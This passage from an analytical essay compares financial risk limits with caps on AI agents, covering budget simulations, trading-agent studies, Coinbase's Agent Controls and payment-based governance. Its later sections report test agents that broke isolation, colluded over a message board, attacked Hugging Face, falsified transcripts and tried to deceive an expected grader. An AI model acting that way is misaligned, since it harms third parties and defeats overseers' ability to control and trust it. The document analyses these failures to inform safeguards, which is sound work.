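A trading firm's gateway treats open orders in much the same way, and databases have used similar methods since the 1980s. Mohammadi's version counts the likely loss against the budget, while the gateway counts the size of the order, so a purchase the company can easily return uses up less of the budget than a contract it can't get out of.

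The shared account also avoids a problem with dividing the budget in advance. If the company split $250,000 equally among fifty agents, each would have $5,000. The charge on a typical order is $7,800, so most agents couldn't place even one.

### What the shared account achieved

With the shared account, none of the 300 runs went over the tolerance. Average exposure was 48% of the tolerance, or about $120,000, whatever the fleet's size.

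A budget of $250,000 allows about $481,000 of orders when each is charged at 52 percent of its value. The company loses an average of 25 percent on those orders, or about $120,000. It leaves more than half its tolerance unused because it charges every order as if it will go badly, and most don't.

The account let through every ordinary order before the price warning, but only about 14 percent of the burst of orders that followed it. That used up the budget, so ordinary orders had to wait until the next day. If the warning was correct, some of the refused orders would have saved the company money. The simulation counts refused orders but doesn't estimate what they would have been worth.

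A larger budget allows more of the burst, but when the budget was set at twice the tolerance, up to a third of runs ended over the tolerance. Two other changes worked better.

- Each job had its own budget within the company's. When one job malfunctioned, capping it at 60 percent of the company's budget let another job complete 89 percent of its work, compared with 48 percent without the cap.
- An official could approve up to 50 extra orders a day. This brought the share of orders that went through after the burst back up to 93 percent and added $75,000 of exposure.

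The software records approved exceptions in a separate account, so approving one doesn't raise the limit for anything else. Credit Suisse and JPMorgan, by contrast, raised the limits. But Mohammadi doesn't count approved exposure as an overrun, so a company that approved too much could still lose more than it could afford.

Mohammadi also tested a halt that stopped all fifty agents once observed losses reached $250,000. When losses were visible immediately, the halt kept exposure to 1.03 times the tolerance. When losses were visible only after a delay of 50 steps, exposure reached 2.2 times the tolerance, almost as high as with no halt. The burst lasted only 50 steps, so most of the purchases were complete before the halt began. Knight's monitoring tool had a similar lag.

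In another test, agents colluded to move $1.5 million by splitting it into small transfers. All of it passed the individual limits, but the shared account let through only $459,000, however small the transfers were, because splitting a transfer doesn't change the total charge.

### Charges and real losses

According to Mohammadi, the account can guarantee that total charges stay within the budget, as long as the software identifies each agent correctly and keeps one consistent record. Real losses can still exceed the budget if the charges are wrong.

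| What goes wrong | Share of runs over the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the charges are right | 0% |
| The charges are half what they should be | 32% |
| The software treats a colluding group's final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| The burst cuts the average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, but the software raises its charges five steps into the burst | 39% |

The fall in recovery is the most worrying of these because it can happen without any mistake or dishonesty by the agents. Suppose all fifty agents buy from the same few suppliers and the company then tries to return everything. The suppliers may refuse, and resale prices may drop. An average order would then lose 75 percent of its value while the account charged only 52 percent, so the account would still show room when the company had none. Archegos's lenders had the same problem when they all had to sell the same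 shares. Raising the charges helps only if the software detects the change very quickly. Raising them after ten steps was no better than leaving them alone.

When charges were set at four times the correct level, only 5 percent of the proposed spending went through. Starting with high charges still makes sense, because the owner would soon notice the blocked spending and could lower them, whereas charges that are too low may look fine until losses occur.

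The simulation assumes that agents respond to the same event in the same way. To test this, Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded runs of AI agents from two public benchmarks. When agents with different jobs encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84 percent took the same outside action. Agents given the same customer-service task also tended to make the same changes, but that is weaker evidence because agents that do a task correctly often do the same thing. Neither result shows how many real purchasing agents would respond to a price warning.

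The accounting was fast, taking 2.6 millionths of a second to reserve and confirm a charge, but it ran on one computer that kept everything in memory. A company would need a record that survives a crash and, if its agents ran on several computers, a way to coordinate that record across them. The simulation also left out refunds and didn't test the full cycle of reserving, confirming and canceling. Refunds would free up room, so a real account might admit more than 14 percent of a burst. The safety results are probably too favorable, since a real company would have to estimate its charges from experience.

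### Four hundred trading agents

A company can put its own agents on a shared account, but not other companies' agents. A limit on each agent may still help if it interrupts a reaction that many agents share. Wang and Saxena tested this in a simulated stock market in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). They recorded how three language models traded a single position, then filled the market with agents that decided the same way.

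The simulation included a crash about the size of the one in May 2010. Prices fell 9.2 percent without the AI agents and 17.3 percent with 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell. Wang and Saxena then added hard loss limits outside the model and an automatic freeze on orders that didn't wait for the model to respond. These controls removed the extra fall, and the result held across 15 variations of the simulation.

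This result differs from the purchasing simulation, where a delayed halt achieved almost nothing. One likely reason is that a fall in share prices is visible immediately, while the loss on a purchase may not be known until the company tries to undo it. Waiting for a language model to decide whether to stop would lose the advantage of seeing the fall immediately.

The effect of a loss limit also depends on what happens when an agent reaches it. A limit that blocks further orders takes sellers out of a falling market. A limit that automatically sells the agent's holdings adds sellers, and 400 such limits set at the same level could make the fall worse. An owner who wants to limit losses may prefer the automatic sale, even though the market would be safer without it.

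Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for AI trading agents and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. They also examined the seven designs with released code, and none enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (an order to sell once losses reach a set level) outside the model.

None of the seven releases contains the code needed to place real orders, which makes this a little less alarming. Anyone who wants to trade with one has to connect it to a broker, and could add limits then. But people build on these designs, and someone who copies one may assume that it is complete. The most popular has over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Four of the seven lacked a component described in their own papers or documentation, and in one case that component was the agent meant to manage risk.

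### Six models with real money

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test in which six AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each received $10,000 to trade on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events. The test ran from January 12 to March 9, 2026. A Kalshi contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60 percent.

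The software enforced several limits that the models couldn't change.

- A model could put no more than 15 percent of its account into one market, based on what it had paid.
- The software refused any trade the model couldn't afford, including fees.
- Each model had a separate account and couldn't borrow, add money or move funds to another account.
- The models could use only approved tools for trading, searching the web and keeping notes.

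These limits are easier to enforce than most of those in earlier sections. A buyer on Kalshi pays for a contract in full and can't lose more than its price, so a cap on what the model has paid also caps what it can lose. The software doesn't need to estimate anything, and a later price change can't put the account into debt.

All six models lost between 16.0 and 30.8 percent of their starting capital. The limits prevented each model from losing more than its $10,000, but they couldn't improve its predictions. The six also traded on another exchange, Polymarket, for the last four weeks under the same 15 percent cap. None lost more than 2.7 percent there, though one made no trades. A concentration limit is a poor guide to how much an agent will lose if the agent keeps making small bad bets.

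The largest loss on any single Kalshi market was $928, well below the roughly $1,500 that the cap allowed on a full account, so the cap may have made little difference to the results. Zhang and colleagues introduced it to stop a model from betting everything at once, but they didn't run a comparison without it, so the test can't show whether any model would have bet everything.

The cap limited each market to 15 percent of the account but didn't limit the total bet on related markets. In the worst session, on February 11, a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 lost 8.99 percent of its account in less than six hours when several related bets went wrong at the same time. At 15 percent each, seven markets are enough to use up an entire account, and if all seven depend on the same weather forecast, the model has in effect made one bet. For each of the six models, weather markets made up between 71 and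 97 percent of the positions it held until the outcome was known. Zhang and colleagues plan to add a check for related positions.

They also acknowledge that the cap has a drawback. A model that correctly gives a 90 percent chance to an event the market prices at 60 cents should be able to bet heavily, but the cap prevents it. The department head's cap had the same drawback.

### Checks outside the prompt

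Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Beyond Forecasting*, 2026) built a trading agent called Raven, in which a language model estimates how likely each event is and ordinary software decides whether to trade and how much to stake. They wanted the limits to hold even when the model is confidently wrong.

The software applies five hard checks.

| Check | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Trade cap | The money in one trade |
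| Exposure cap | The total in all open positions |
| Event cap | The total in contracts that depend on the same event |
| Stop-loss | The loss on one position, which the software closes at a set percentage |
| Drawdown halt | New positions, once the account has fallen a set percentage from its peak |

The event cap addresses part of the problem Grok had. It would count several contracts on the price of oil together, but might not include a related contract on an election in an oil-producing country.

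Raven normally stakes a quarter of the amount given by the Kelly formula, a rule for sizing bets. If *p* is the model's estimate of the probability and *q* is the price, the stake is one quarter of (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*), multiplied by the money available. In March 2026, Raven estimated an 82 percent chance that oil would stay below $100 a barrel until the end of the month, when the market price implied 34.6 percent. This gave a stake of 18.1 percent of the account, or $1,812 out of $10,000. The cap in Prediction Arena would have allowed only $1,500.

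The stake grows with the gap between the model's forecast and the market's, which is largest when the model has found a bargain or made a serious mistake. To study this, Wang and colleagues replayed Raven's past decisions under different rules, keeping the model's forecasts the same.

| Rule | Trades | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Stake $10 whenever the forecast looks profitable | 58 | −10.7% |
| Stake more when the model disagrees more with the market | 58 | −55.5% |
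| Apply Raven's checks and stake $10 | 42 | −4.7% |
| Apply Raven's checks and its usual stakes | 42 | +15.9% |

The worst result came from letting the model's confidence set the stake without any checks, which is a warning for anyone whose AI agent estimates the risk of its own actions. The evidence that the checks helped on their own is weaker. With $10 stakes, they improved the return from −10.7 to −4.7 percent, but both figures have margins of error well over ten percentage points. The return was positive only with Raven's formula for choosing stakes, and that result comes from a small set of trades.

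The replay also held every position until the outcome was known or the study ended, so it did not test the stop-loss. Raven has also traded with real money and made $53.92 on 20 predictions, which is too few to show much.

### A ceiling on each action

The limits on Raven and the Prediction Arena models apply to trades, whose cost is easy to state. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose a similar ceiling for AI agents that deal with customers, for example by issuing refunds or changing credit limits. They haven't tested the proposal.

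An agent may act alone only if the size of the action's consequence, usually measured in dollars, is at or below a set ceiling. It must refer anything larger to a person. The ceiling does not depend on how confident the agent is, because an agent can be very confident that it is doing what a customer asked for when the customer didn't want it. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend that someone outside the team that built the agent set the ceiling, and that it be lower for agents that act without supervision or whose actions are hard to reverse.

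This is close to an authority matrix with a single row. Because an agent could take thousands of actions just below *κ*, the proposal adds a ceiling *K* on the total over a rolling period. Suppose an agent may refund up to $200 at a time and $5,000 in any 24 hours. The rolling limit prevents it from refunding $5,000 by 11:55 p.m. and another $5,000 just after midnight, which a budget that resets at midnight would allow.

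Aldridge and Krawciw suggest calculating a combined total for agents that use the same underlying model, because a vendor update could change all of them at once. This goes further than the legal rules on aggregating traders' positions, but it would still cover only one company's agents.

For actions with no obvious price, such as suspending an account, the company would have to choose a severity score. A poorly chosen score would weaken the check, just as poorly chosen charges would weaken Mohammadi's account.

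Aldridge and Krawciw also simulate a change that a ceiling can miss. A trading program has a fixed position limit and trades slightly less when costs are high. Partway through, it starts reacting to costs six times as strongly. No position exceeds the limit, so the limit alone would give no reason to investigate.

A monitor that compared costs with the program's decisions detected the change after 55 periods. A monitor that could also rerun the program with different costs detected it after seven. A simpler sign was how often the limit cut a trade, which rose from almost never before the change to a quarter of all periods afterward. A firm that followed ESMA's advice to count how often each check blocks an order would probably have seen that something was wrong.

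### Coinbase's Agent Controls

In June 2026, Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents, which lets customers' AI agents trade for them. Coinbase compared this to giving the agent a gift card instead of a bank account, and said customers would soon be able to set precise limits. It announced these limits, called Agent Controls, on November 11, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026).

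The Paypers, a trade publication, describes three controls that customers can use now.

- A maximum size for each trade, such as $100.
- A maximum volume for any 24 hours. Coinbase doesn't execute a trade that would exceed it.
- An "auto-stop" that prevents the agent from trading once the portfolio has lost a set percentage, such as 5 percent. Only the customer can turn trading back on.

Another control, which isn't available yet, will let customers rule out whole categories, such as derivatives.

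Coinbase says the limits run on its servers and that customers change them through their own accounts, which require a password and a second form of identification. According to the company, an agent therefore can't raise its own limits. These claims don't come from an independent test.

When a spending limit applies, Coinbase refuses any order whose value it can't work out, according to its developer documentation. A rule like that would have stopped Citigroup's $444 billion basket. But Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it and leaves out fees, so an order to buy at the market price can cost more than the estimate. A customer can avoid this by having the agent specify the amount to spend.

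The spending limits don't apply to orders that close a position, so an agent that has used up its allowance can still reduce its risk. They also don't apply to transfers between a customer's own portfolios, so keeping the agent's money in a separate portfolio limits how much it can lose only if the agent has no access to the others.

Each of the three controls leaves a gap. The volume limit caps how much the agent trades in a day, not how much it holds. With a daily limit of $1,000, the agent could buy $30,000 of a single cryptocurrency in a month, if the portfolio contained that much. Mohammadi found a similar weakness in budgets that reset. When colluding agents spread their transfers over three days, 72 percent of the money got through.

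The auto-stop, like Mohammadi's halt, acts only after a loss has occurred. It stops the agent from trading but doesn't sell what the agent has already bought, so a 5 percent threshold won't keep the loss to 5 percent if the portfolio continues to fall. Under Coinbase's terms, customers still bear the losses their agents cause.

The controls apply to one customer at a time, so they don't limit what thousands of customers' agents do together. Someone who gives an agent accounts at several exchanges would also have to add up the limits, which Archegos's lenders couldn't do.

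### How close is agentic trading?

Traders who spoke to Risk.net in November 2026, the month Coinbase announced its controls, thought agentic trading was still far off. The research supports some caution. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) found 80 studies that tested AI trading systems by having them trade and tracking the results, usually on past data or in simulations. Only 47 of those studies clearly accounted for trading costs.

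Individual customers, though, have already begun letting AI agents trade. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood, an American brokerage app, had more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026. Both reports may be accurate, because a person can let an agent trade with $500 of savings long before a bank would let one trade with its own capital.

Financial firms don't seem well prepared for the change. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72 percent of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. Aldridge and Krawciw looked at regulatory filings by 100 of the largest American money managers. Seventy-five disclosed using AI in some form, and 24 of those reported a formal policy governing its use.

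## What do financial limits depend on that AI caps may lack?

Coinbase can refuse an AI agent's trade because the trade can't happen without Coinbase. The order has a value in dollars, it comes from an identified customer's account, and Coinbase keeps its own record of it. Financial limits depend on these conditions and others, such as capital to absorb losses and laws that punish the people responsible. Most of these conditions are already met when an agent pays for something, but perhaps none are when it copies a file.

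### The case for using the payment system

Denton (2025) makes a strong case for building on these conditions in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog. Peter Denton works on payments at the Bank but was giving his own views. Governments that want to control AI development have focused on advanced chips, because chips are easy to detect, count and withhold, and few companies make them. Denton argues that money has the same properties, and that controls on it would still work after a developer has released a model.

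An agent with money can hire people, advertise, or buy computing power to run more copies of itself, so a cap on its money also limits these activities. Banks and card networks already block payments under sanctions and money-laundering laws. Denton points out that this enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it creates enough obstacles. He suggests registering the wallets that agents control, capping the value or volume of their payments, restricting what they may buy, and preparing to cut agents off in an emergency. Governments could loosen these rules later if the fears proved exaggerated.

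In his example, a Washington Post journalist's agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking the journalist first, although it was supposed to. A payment service that required the journalist's approval for every purchase would have blocked this one, whatever had gone wrong inside the agent.

Denton goes further, claiming that AI systems can't act at a meaningful scale in today's economy without financial access. Ten months later, a group of agents broke into another company's systems without needing to buy anything.

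### What a cap would have registered at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit security flaws by running tens of thousands of agents in environments that it meant to isolate from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fake success.

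OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13 and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

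The agents used software flaws, credentials that other people had left exposed online, and a cloud machine that someone else was renting, none of which required a payment. Different kinds of cap would have detected different parts of the incident.

| What the cap counts | What it would probably have registered |
|---|---|
| Payments to outsiders | Little or nothing |
| Tokens used by each agent | Ordinary use of a large budget |
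| Requests to a shared service | Unusually heavy traffic |
| Messages to other agents, with a limit of zero | The first message, if the software recognized it as one |

A dollar cap could have flagged less serious events ahead of more serious ones. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 worth of model calls in six days, which would set off most spending alarms, but copying a stolen password could cost an agent almost nothing.

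The agents already had individual budgets, some large enough to last several days. One agent handed its research to another that had the same task and far more budget left. Others looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and so had little left to lose. They persuaded these agents to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the group useful information.

Smaller budgets would probably have reduced the number of attackers. OpenAI found that an agent's chance of joining the message board and the attack could rise with the number of reasoning tokens and with the difficulty of its task. The 22 percent of tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Stopping agents earlier on those tasks would have left them less time to look for ways to cheat. But a smaller budget doesn't limit the damage that the remaining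 attackers can do. OpenAI had also given the agents large budgets because it wanted to measure the most they could achieve.

The number of requests was a better warning sign. Heavy traffic from agents made a shared software service unavailable on July 4, a week before the intrusion. A limit like the one on trading firms' messages might have stopped the traffic sooner, but someone would still have had to respond properly. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. After the outage, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

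### A common unit

Knight's unwanted positions were spread over 154 stocks, but the firm could still add them up in dollars, which measured both the limit and the harm. Hugging Face, by contrast, lost control of credentials and private data, whose value depends on what they give access to and who obtains them.

Courts and insurers put a price on the harm from stolen data, but usually afterward, when they know what the thief did with it. An owner who sets a cap in dollars needs that price before the agent acts. The owner could count something else, such as the number of accounts the agent can open, but would then have no obvious way to add ten accounts to $500 of spending.

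### A gateway that every action must pass

A trade requires another party. If the exchange rejects a trader's order and nobody else accepts it, she acquires nothing, however sophisticated her program is. Copying a file doesn't require anyone's consent, so the process has no built-in point at which someone can refuse it.

Cryptocurrency is a possible objection to Denton's argument, because an agent could hold and spend it outside the banking system. Denton replies that most hiring and purchasing still depends on regulated finance, and that an agent with cryptocurrency usually has to convert it into ordinary money at some point. He also expects large exchanges and issuers to become new chokepoints. This is a good answer for an agent that has to buy goods or pay people, but not for one that can take resources without paying for them.

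Engineers can build gateways for other actions. OpenAI's agents were supposed to obtain outside software only through a shared service, but they used that service to get out. A payment gateway may be easier to defend because it has to handle only a few kinds of request, while OpenAI's service had many functions that the agents could explore. Still, the incident shows that a gateway needs to withstand attacks by the agents it controls. Stock exchanges seldom have to expect such attacks from their members.

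### A person to hold responsible

Every account at a broker belongs to a person or company, and the CFTC's aggregation rules combine the positions of people who act together. The law article *How to Count AIs* argues that the first question after an AI causes harm will be which AI did it. AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and what looks like one agent may already be several programs running on different models.

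OpenAI had made this harder by giving many agents the same credential for the shared service. The credential showed that whoever was using the service had permission, but not which agent it was. OpenAI stopped issuing it to new research jobs in early July. Giving each agent its own credential is ordinary engineering, and Denton's register of wallets would do something similar for payments.

The law can also avoid the question by holding the owner responsible for every copy, but that works once investigators know who the owner is. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, and OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20. A financial exchange would have known from the start which member sent the orders.

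### Records that the agent doesn't keep

Each side of a trade keeps its own record of it, so Kerviel could falsify his bank's books but not the exchange's. Hugging Face, the victim, also had its own records, which helped show that it and OpenAI were investigating the same event. By the time OpenAI contacted the company on July 20, it had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face also reported that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage.

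A seller records a sale because it wants to be paid, but many actions have no counterparty with a reason to keep careful records. If an agent deletes its owner's files or sends private information to a stranger, the owner may have only the logs from the agent's own environment. The owner can have a separate system keep a log, but has to set this up in advance.

### Capital to pay for the loss

A limit restricts how large a loss can become, but somebody still has to pay for the loss. Credit Suisse had enough capital to survive its loss on Archegos, but investors had to rescue Knight after its accident. Lenders also hold margin from their clients to cover losses.

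An AI agent can stay within a budget its owner can easily afford and still cause someone else a much larger loss. For example, an agent with $500 to spend could expose another company's customer records. GARP, an association of risk managers, quotes the lawyer Mark McCreary as saying that the traditional law of principals and agents doesn't fit AI agents neatly. He thinks companies may be strictly liable for what their agents do, meaning they would be liable even if they didn't intend or predict it.

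Strict liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but it doesn't compensate the victim if the company can't pay. Lawmakers could require insurance or a deposit for agents with dangerous kinds of access. Choosing the amount would be the hard part. A broker can base margin on years of price data, but an insurer would have little comparable data on AI agents and might face thousands of claims at once if many copies had the same flaw.

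### Cancellation and reversal

Traders can sometimes undo a mistake, though less often than the Goldman Sachs case suggests. Knight's trades stood in all but six stocks. Under the exchanges' rule on clearly erroneous trades, when an event affected 20 or more stocks, a trade could be canceled only if its price was at least 30 percent away from a reference price. The rule is strict because canceling a trade hurts the other party, who may already have sold the shares to someone else.

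Whether an AI agent's action can be reversed depends on what the agent did. An owner can restore a deleted database from a backup, or cancel an order for servers before the provider delivers them. Hugging Face could disable its stolen credentials by replacing them, but it couldn't make anyone who had read a private file forget the contents.

Where reversal is impossible, an organization can prepare to keep operating. Seers (2026) reports that the Bank of England is considering whether banks need "enhanced recovery" for their core systems, so that one bank could take over another's basic functions during a disruption. This would help customers who need to make payments, but it would not protect customers whose data had leaked.

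### Penalties that people fear

Firms can safely leave some limits soft because most traders have careers and savings to lose. Fear doesn't deter every trader, though, and the prospect of prison didn't stop Nick Leeson or Jérôme Kerviel, who both received prison sentences.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face often acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. METR found that they joined anyway because they expected the research to be useful and tended to help other agents. Knowing the rule made little difference to agents that lacked a reason to obey it.

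Training and instructions may partly replace deterrence. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell by more than 99 percent when they ran with the software and instructions it normally supplies with its coding product. OpenAI was measuring its own product, and a low rate is less reassuring when a company runs many agents. The same reduction would still leave up to seven of 700 attackers, and a single agent had found the credentials that the others used.

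Penalties can also apply to people. FMSB (2026), an industry body that writes standards for financial markets, says human coders, traders and managers should be clearly accountable for a machine's decisions. Accountability gives them a reason to set limits carefully and test them, but it is less useful when they couldn't reasonably have foreseen what the agent would do. FMSB also said in February 2026 that highly autonomous trading systems with no human supervision did not yet exist in financial markets, so nobody had tested its principle on the hardest cases.

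### When an agent interferes with the measurement

A capable agent may learn what a limit measures and change its behavior, or falsify the measurement. Human traders have done both, as at Amaranth and JPMorgan. The usual remedy is to have someone independent measure the risk.

The July incident shows why it may not be enough. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it found were small tests that were easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its automated graders and monitors ultimately use. The two findings may concern different records.

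Kerviel had to forge each document himself, whereas the agents shared their technique on the message board, where other agents could use it immediately. Some also gained administrator access to the service that carried their messages. An independent record is much less reliable if the agent can break into the system that holds it, and these agents had broken into systems at two companies.

Expecting a check also changed what the agents did. They had worked out an answer that would have earned full marks, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject it. OpenAI wasn't running such a grader, but the agents looked for ways to deceive it, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. An owner who adds a control should therefore consider both what it would block and what an agent would do to get around it.

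Investigators may also depend on the systems they are investigating. METR had too many transcripts to read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. METR didn't notice the model lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have detected a lie. Payment records are much simpler to check, because a bank can compare an agent's reported spending with the money that left the account without asking another AI to interpret the records.

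### Which gaps can engineering and law close?

For an agent that causes harm by spending money, engineers and lawmakers can supply most of what is missing. They can give each agent its own credential, have the bank track its spending, make the owner liable, and require insurance. Regulators have slowly started to consider this. Computer Weekly reports that a committee of British MPs criticized the Bank of England and the FCA in January 2026 for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. In June, according to Seers, Breeden acknowledged possible gaps after officials had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

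A spending cap of *C* dollars also limits harm if an agent can do at most *k* dollars of harm for each dollar it spends, because the total harm is then at most *k* × *C*. For a buyer on Kalshi, *k* is 1, since a contract can't lose more than its price. For a client who deposits $1 for every $5 of shares, *k* is 5. But if an agent can do serious harm without spending anything, no value of *k* is large enough, and even a cap of zero dollars doesn't limit that harm.

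Finance has harms like this too. A bank employee can leak a customer list without making a trade, so no position limit applies. Banks try to prevent leaks by restricting who can open the list. The equivalent for an AI agent is to deny it access to the data or tool, or to require approval before it uses them.

A stress-loss limit comes closer to measuring such harm than a spending cap does, but it relies on knowing what the agent can reach. A list of what OpenAI had permitted its agents to do as of July 7 would not have included entering Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI concluded that establishing a security guarantee once isn't enough, because changes to a system can accidentally break the guarantee. It recommends several independent controls for each security objective, and continual testing by AI agents that try to break those controls.
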